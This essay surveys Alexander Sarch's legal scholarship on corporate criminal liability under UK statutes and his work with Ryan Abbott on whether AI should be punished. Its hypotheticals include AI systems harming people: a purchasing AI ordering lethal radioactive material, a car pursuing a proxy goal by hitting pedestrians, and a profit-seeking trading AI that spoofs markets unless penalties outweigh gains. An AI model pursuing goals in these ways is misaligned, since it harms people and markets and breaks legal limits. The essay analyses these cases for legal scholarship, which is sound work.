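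He also thought courts might adopt the rule without new legislation. Section 196 applied when a senior manager "commits a relevant offence". On a strict reading, one manager must do everything the offence requires. Sarch argued that this would conflict with earlier cases, which suggest that a junior employee can perform the actus reus while a directing mind has the mens rea. On his wider reading, a manager also "commits" an offence by orchestrating its elements through other people, even if no single person has the whole guilty mind.

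The earlier cases only partly support Sarch's position. They separate the act from the guilty mind, but someone at the top still has a complete guilty mind, whereas Sarch would assemble one from pieces. A court could also treat the statute as an addition to the common law rule, and a strict reading of the statute would then leave the earlier cases untouched.

There is also direct authority against Sarch in a manslaughter case, *Attorney General's Reference (No 2 of 1999)*, where the Court of Appeal rejected any role for aggregation. He replied that the court was applying the old doctrine of a single directing mind, and that Parliament has since allowed juries in corporate manslaughter cases to consider a company's systems and attitudes as a whole. Civil courts have also been unreceptive. Mondaq's *Corporate dishonesty mental states cannot be aggregated to establish fraud* describes a ruling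 that English law does not recognise "composite fraud", in which one person knows the facts and another knows that the statement is false. Sarch claimed only that his reading was available if judges were willing to interpret the Act by its broad purpose, and that prosecutors should try it in a test case.

### From one extreme to the other

Parliament has since repealed section 196 and replaced it with section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026 and covers all crimes. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting "within the actual or apparent scope of their authority", the organisation commits it too. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing or organising all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to do so. The rule excludes some offences committed entirely abroad. Hargreaves (2026),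 in *Section 250*, warns that having reasonable procedures is not a defence for a company.

On 30 April, just after the Act became law, Sarch (2026) wrote in *Corporate criminal law in the UK has massively changed this week* that the UK had gone from unusually narrow corporate liability to unusually broad within four years. He pointed out that a company could now be guilty of a manager's drink driving if it happened on the job. Unlike in the United States, the manager need not have meant to benefit the company, so a court could convict a company even when it was the crime's main victim. Sarch wondered whether companies would have to adopt costly new compliance measures, and whether they would monitor their senior managers more invasively, perhaps even outside working hours.

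Sarch did not say whether the new Act closes the gap he had found in 2024. Its wording suggests that it mostly does not, though this is an inference and not his own conclusion. The Act extends the rule to other crimes, but section 250 still requires a senior manager to commit an offence, and the careful Sam has not committed fraud or assisted it.

Section 250 may help a little. Section 196 covered managers who assisted certain economic crimes, while section 250 covers managers who assist any crime, including strict liability offences. If filing an inaccurate emissions report is an offence even when the mistake is innocent, Sam may well believe that his scheme will lead to that offence. A court might convict both him and the company of assisting it. But the company would be guilty of helping to bring about a false report, which is much less serious than fraud.

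Sarch's wider reading could in principle apply to section 250, which still uses the word "commits". A prosecutor could argue that Parliament has twice shown that it wants broader corporate liability. The company's lawyers could answer that Parliament has twice required a senior manager to commit the offence, and has never provided for combining what different employees know. They could also point out that Sarch's rule would then extend beyond economic crimes, letting courts construct a guilty mind for any offence that requires knowledge.

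## How did Sarch come to write about punishing AI, and what did he conclude?

By 2019 Sarch had a theory of what makes an act culpable and an argument that the law can treat a company as having a guilty mind. His Surrey colleague Ryan Abbott came to the subject through work on AI. Abbott had written in 2018 about how accident law should deal with harm done by computers, and he argues more broadly for "AI legal neutrality". The Breaker's *'AI challenges traditional concepts of human exceptionality'* explains this as the idea that legal outcomes should depend on behaviour, not on whether the actor is human or a machine. Taken to its limit, the idea might suggest punishing a machine for anything that would be a crime if a person did it.

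Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, argued that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, but that punishing it is not justified. The *UC Davis Law Review* published the article in November 2019, the same year as *Criminally Ignorant* and Sarch's chapter on corporate punishment. Abbott (2020) covered much of the same material alone in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the book *The Reasonable Robot*. The joint article was republished as a book chapter under the same title in 2024. The argument is joint, but the article's footnotes cite Sarch's earlier work at several important steps.

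### The shopper and the striped shirts

The article opens with a 2015 art project in which a program called Random Darknet Shopper had $100 in bitcoin to spend every week at an online marketplace, and a Swiss gallery exhibited whatever arrived. The program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, but later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

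Abbott and Sarch consider this case fairly easy because, if it had happened in the United States, prosecutors could have charged the people who supplied the bitcoin and hosted the exhibition. Abbott and Sarch invent a harder case, in which Harvard uses an AI to buy class materials for new students. The AI learns from students' online discussions of engineering projects, orders radioactive material on the dark web and has it sent to student housing, where it kills people. The programmers had lawful aims and took reasonable care, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the purchase.

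In another example, two expert programmers each write part of the software for a self-driving car. The parts interact in a way neither programmer could have foreseen, and the car deliberately drives into people wearing striped shirts.

Abbott and Sarch call such cases Hard AI Crimes. In these cases, an AI does something that would be criminal if a person did it, but no identifiable person is criminally culpable. The harm is irreducible, meaning that the law cannot feasibly or sensibly trace it to the fault of particular people. Thousands of programmers may have contributed to the software over many years, making an inquiry impractical. Or a court could trace the harm to several people, but each person's lapse was too slight to be worth criminalizing. An anonymous hacker whom the police cannot find is a different problem, which also exists without AI.

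They think almost all crimes involving AI are reducible, because existing law applies to most of the people behind them. Someone who programs an AI to steal is guilty in much the same way as an adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs. Developers are reckless if they see a serious risk that their system will kill someone and release it anyway without good reason.

The law can sometimes hold people responsible for harm they could not have foreseen. In the United States, a burglar who startles a homeowner into a fatal heart attack may be guilty of murder, because the burglary was already a serious crime. If hackers used an AI to drain a fund and the AI unexpectedly shut down an electricity grid, a similar rule could make them liable for the blackout. Abbott and Sarch suggest a new offence for such cases. But none of these rules would apply to Harvard's programmers, who intended no harm,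 could not have foreseen it and were committing no other crime.

### Would punishing an AI do any good?

Abbott and Sarch set three tests for any punishment. It must bring real benefits, it must respect limits such as the rule against punishing people more than they deserve, and there must be no better alternative.

Deterrence is one usual benefit of punishment. Peter Asaro, who writes about law and robotics, argues that punishment deters only moral agents who can see that their own choices resemble those of someone already punished. Abbott and Sarch agree that the AI of their day would probably not respond to punishment, but reply that punishing it could still deter people. If a court had a harmful AI destroyed, the owner would lose the income from it, so developers, owners and users would have a reason to avoid creating or running dangerous systems.

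This reply is weakest in the cases that interest them most. Harvard's programmers had already taken reasonable care, so the threat of losing the system could only make them take more care than the law normally requires, or keep a useful product off the market. The threat might still encourage research into dangers that nobody yet understands, a real but rather indirect benefit.

Punishment also expresses condemnation, which may matter to victims. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan has argued that people harmed by robots may need revenge against the robot itself to feel satisfied. Abbott and Sarch accept that a conviction could vindicate victims, but they cite the philosopher David Lewis's point that it is unjust to satisfy an unjust public demand for blood through the law. They also fear that convicting an AI would suggest that it is a responsible actor on a par with a human being.

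Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, reviewed the research on the public's wish to punish AI and found that very little is known about it. In work by Lima and colleagues, participants said they wanted to punish AI systems that had done harm. But most would not grant an AI the assets or independence that punishment seems to presuppose, and they doubted that punishing it would deter it or amount to retribution. In an older experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, people gave up some of their own money so that a computer that had cheated them would get less, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

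Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" between what the public expects and what the courts deliver. This is a problem for any proposal to punish a human in the machine's place, including Abbott and Sarch's, because victims cannot simply decide to be satisfied with that punishment. But the evidence so far does not show how large the gap is, or that destroying a program would close it.

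### Can an AI be culpable?

An AI seems to be the wrong kind of thing to punish. If it has no mind, it cannot have the mens rea that most crimes require, and if it cannot weigh reasons, it cannot be culpable. Abbott and Sarch think punishing an AI could harm the criminal law, because courts would be condemning something that had not met the law's requirements. They do not think it would be unfair to the AI, which they assume feels nothing.

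Gabriel Hallevy, perhaps the best-known defender of punishing AI, holds that courts may convict any AI that meets every element of an offence, just as they may convict a company. Ying Hu would limit criminal liability to robots that can make morally significant decisions, communicate those decisions to humans and act without immediate supervision. She argues that such robots may be moral agents. Abbott and Sarch need only the weaker claim that the law could treat an AI as culpable in the legal sense, which Sarch distinguishes from moral blame. In *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Giannini classes Hallevy and Hu as "expansionists" and Abbott and Sarch as "moderates".

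They offer three ways of making an AI eligible for punishment. One is to attribute the guilty mind of a developer, owner or user to the AI, much as American courts attribute an employee's guilty mind to a company. This would work in many ordinary cases, where a court could also convict the human, but not in a Hard AI Crime, where there is no guilty human mind to attribute.

Alternatively, legislators could create strict liability offences that only an AI can commit. Strict liability is usually criticised for punishing the innocent, which matters less if the defendant is a machine with no claim to be treated as it deserves. These offences still normally require a voluntary act, which means a movement that a conscious mind guides. Legislators could get round this requirement by giving AI systems a legal duty to avoid certain harms and punishing the failure to do so. However, a conviction without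 fault expresses less condemnation, and condemnation was one of the main reasons for convicting an AI.

The third proposal, a direct test of the AI's own mens rea, owes the most to Sarch's version of the insufficient regard theory, which largely disregards private motives. A machine may have no such motives, but it can still behave in ways that give people's interests too little weight. So the law could deem an AI culpable if the AI can take account of human interests and legal requirements and acts in a way that is inconsistent with giving them proper weight.

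Abbott and Sarch borrow from the philosopher Michael Bratman to decide whether an AI *intended* a result. They ask whether it was adjusting its behaviour to make the result more likely. For example, a car that intends to hit a pedestrian will change course when the pedestrian moves. An AI *knows* a fact, for legal purposes, if it behaves in enough ways as though the fact were practically certain. It might say so when asked, rely on the fact in its plans, and change those plans if it learns that the fact is doubtful. The test for recklessness would be similar, but with a lower probability.

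In a footnote, Abbott and Sarch consider a more awkward case. Suppose a car's real aim is to reduce the shadows on the road, because fewer shadows are correlated with more reliable driving, and it hits pedestrians to achieve this. They suspect that the car hits the pedestrians intentionally, as a means to its goal, just as someone who kills a relative for an inheritance kills intentionally.

They also suggest adapting the collective knowledge doctrine, citing Sarch's defence of it in *Criminally Ignorant*. If developers were reckless in designing or testing an AI, a court could treat the AI as reckless too. But the court could then often convict the developers themselves, with little need to convict the AI.

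The direct test also has a gap. Sarch requires a failure of the "repulsion mechanism" that keeps people from crime, and the nearest equivalent in an AI is some ability to take account of the law and of other people. Harvard's shopper may lack this ability, because nobody thought a program for buying class materials would need it. It would then escape conviction, while a more carefully designed AI that did the same thing could be guilty. Abbott and Sarch, who present the test as a sketch, note that a court could more easily find a guilty mind in a car whose code amounts to "if you flip me off then I run you over" than in a machine-learning system that does the same for reasons nobody can explain, though there seems to be no moral difference between them.

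Abbott and Sarch also answer two objections familiar from the debate about punishing companies. The first is that some human is always at fault if one looks hard enough. They reply that the law could guarantee this only by criminalising momentary inattention and tiny errors of judgment, and by letting the police search for them whenever an AI did harm. The second is that destroying an AI hurts an innocent owner. They answer that imprisoning a parent hurts innocent children, and that a court could often have the AI reprogrammed instead.

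It is also unclear whether any of this would be punishment. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart defined punishment as involving pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant", and an AI experiences nothing as unpleasant. Abbott and Sarch suggest that shutting down an AI might still be bad for it, as physical damage is bad for a plant, and cite Sarch's partly objective theory of well-being. But that theory was about people, and the philosopher Joel Feinberg denied that anything without at least rudimentary cognition has interests of its own. As a fallback, Abbott and Sarch suggest that a court might convict an AI even if nothing done to it afterwards could count as punishment.

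### Why they would punish people instead

Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI could do some good and that no principle rules it out completely, but that other measures would do nearly as much good with smaller drawbacks. To punish an AI, courts would need difficult expert evidence about how it worked, and legislators would have to make AI systems legal persons, at least to the extent of giving them duties. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a special legal status for robots, and more than 150 experts objected in an open letter. The European Commission did not take up the idea in its 2021 proposal for an AI Act, according to *Forms of Robot Liability*.

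Abbott and Sarch worry most about "rights creep". An AI that began with only duties might gradually acquire rights, as American companies have acquired rights to political speech and religious belief. Those rights could then restrict what people may do.

They would rather create new crimes for people, such as using AI maliciously or recklessly, or failing to design, test and monitor it responsibly. For Hard AI Crimes they propose that every AI have a Responsible Person. For a commercial product, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems it would be the owner, or the developer if there is no owner, or the user if nobody can identify a developer. The Responsible Person would have a legal duty to supervise the AI and would commit a crime by negligently or recklessly failing in that duty. The conviction would be for that failure, not for what the AI did. Abbott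 and Sarch also consider punishing the Responsible Person without proof of fault, but have serious reservations about it.

Civil law could address much of the remaining problem. The Responsible Person might have to compensate victims, or a small tax on AI could pay for a compensation fund, like the American scheme for people injured by vaccines. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, considers existing English common law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI.

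These measures would reduce Hard AI Crimes but not eliminate them. If the Responsible Person does everything the law requires and the AI still kills someone, the victim's family may receive compensation, but nobody is guilty. Abbott and Sarch can accept this because they had seen no such high-profile case by 2019. They did not estimate how often such cases would occur, and they acknowledged that the balance might change as AI did more.

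### Deterring the machine itself

The most direct later response, Nerantzi and Sartor's *'Hard AI Crime'* (2024), accepts their term but addresses a different question. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that the AI cannot rightly be blamed, because it cannot respond to moral reasons, and neither can a human who did nothing wrong. They would instead deter the AI directly, outside the criminal law, with sanctions designed to influence its calculations.

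Their example is an AI trader whose only goal is profit. It discovers that it can make money by "spoofing", which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. Suppose that spoofing is worth 10 units to the trader if undetected and 8 if detected, since detection damages the firm's reputation. Honest trading is worth 2. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the expected value of spoofing is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6, so the trader cheats. A penalty of 100 for detected spoofing lowers the expected value to 0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4, so the trader behaves honestly.

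Asaro's doubt about deterrence applies less to a machine like this, which doesn't need to see itself as similar to other offenders. But the method depends on the trader's estimate of the risk of detection. On the same figures, it would go back to spoofing if that estimate fell below about 8 per cent. Someone must also build it to count penalties as costs, and a designer who can do that could perhaps program it to obey the law instead. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that a law-abiding machine is possible, but think a single calculation of costs may be technically simpler. They think it would also suit civil law, which sometimes lets people cause harm if they pay for it.

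The Max Planck Institute's current research project *AI Crime* combines this idea with human liability. It proposes building a legal compliance mechanism into AI agents and punishing only the people who omit it or delegate carelessly. This is close to Abbott and Sarch's proposed crimes of irresponsible design and supervision.

Others would hold companies liable. Mihailis Diamantis, who also defends collective knowledge, proposes that when a firm controls an AI and benefits from it, the law should count the AI's conduct as the firm's. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* calls this "an elegant repair" but prefers a new offence for AI companies. Both approaches condemn a defendant the law already recognises, so they avoid the problem of making AI a legal person.

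### What has changed since 2019

Abbott and Sarch described all AI as "narrow", giving the example of a system that could beat the world champion at the board game Go but could not translate English into French unless someone programmed it to. They also cited expert opinion that general AI was probably at least a couple of decades away. Today a single model can translate, write software and carry out long tasks as an agent, and many researchers expect general AI much sooner.

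This makes foreseeability harder to judge. The developers of a system that can do almost anything can foresee that it will cause some harm, but not necessarily which harm. Abbott and Sarch opposed a rule that would make releasing a system a crime whenever some serious harm was foreseeable, since most early developers of the internet would have been guilty under it. Their objection is still good, but following it may leave more harm unpunished as systems become more capable.

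Their direct test of mens rea now seems more practical. They assumed that AI systems were not designed to be sensitive to criminal prohibitions, but developers now train models to refuse many illegal requests. A court could also ask a language model what it knew, though its answers might not accurately describe what caused its behaviour.

Abbott and Sarch's tests can be applied to the spoofing trader, although it is not their own example. The trader seems to meet their standard for intention, since it places orders as part of a plan to cancel them. Destroying it would cost the firm money and might deter other firms. But researchers have now published warnings that a profit-seeking trader may learn to manipulate markets, so a firm that runs one without checks may well be negligent or even reckless. The firm would still not be guilty of market manipulation if that crime requires intention.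 It could be guilty of the new offence Abbott and Sarch propose, failing to test and monitor an AI responsibly, and there would then be little reason to prosecute the trader.

Sarch later wrote about automated trading with Mikolaj Barczentewicz and Natasha Vasan. According to the University of Surrey, one of their 2024 articles examines bots that read pending transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, simulate them and copy the profitable ones. They argue that this is generally lawful in the United States, because the transactions are public and everyone competes over their order. Exceptions include cases where the bot's operator also controls which transactions go into a block, or where the bot copies a crime such as an attempted hack.

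Another 2024 article considers people who profit from choosing the order of transactions, a business that made $600 million between 2020 and 2022. It argues that a court could treat some of these techniques as market manipulation, especially when they exploit transactions that users had sent privately. The article does not recommend a strict ban, because its effects are uncertain. A bot that copies a hack without its owner's knowledge is a little like Harvard's shopper, except that its owner set it to copy whatever was profitable.
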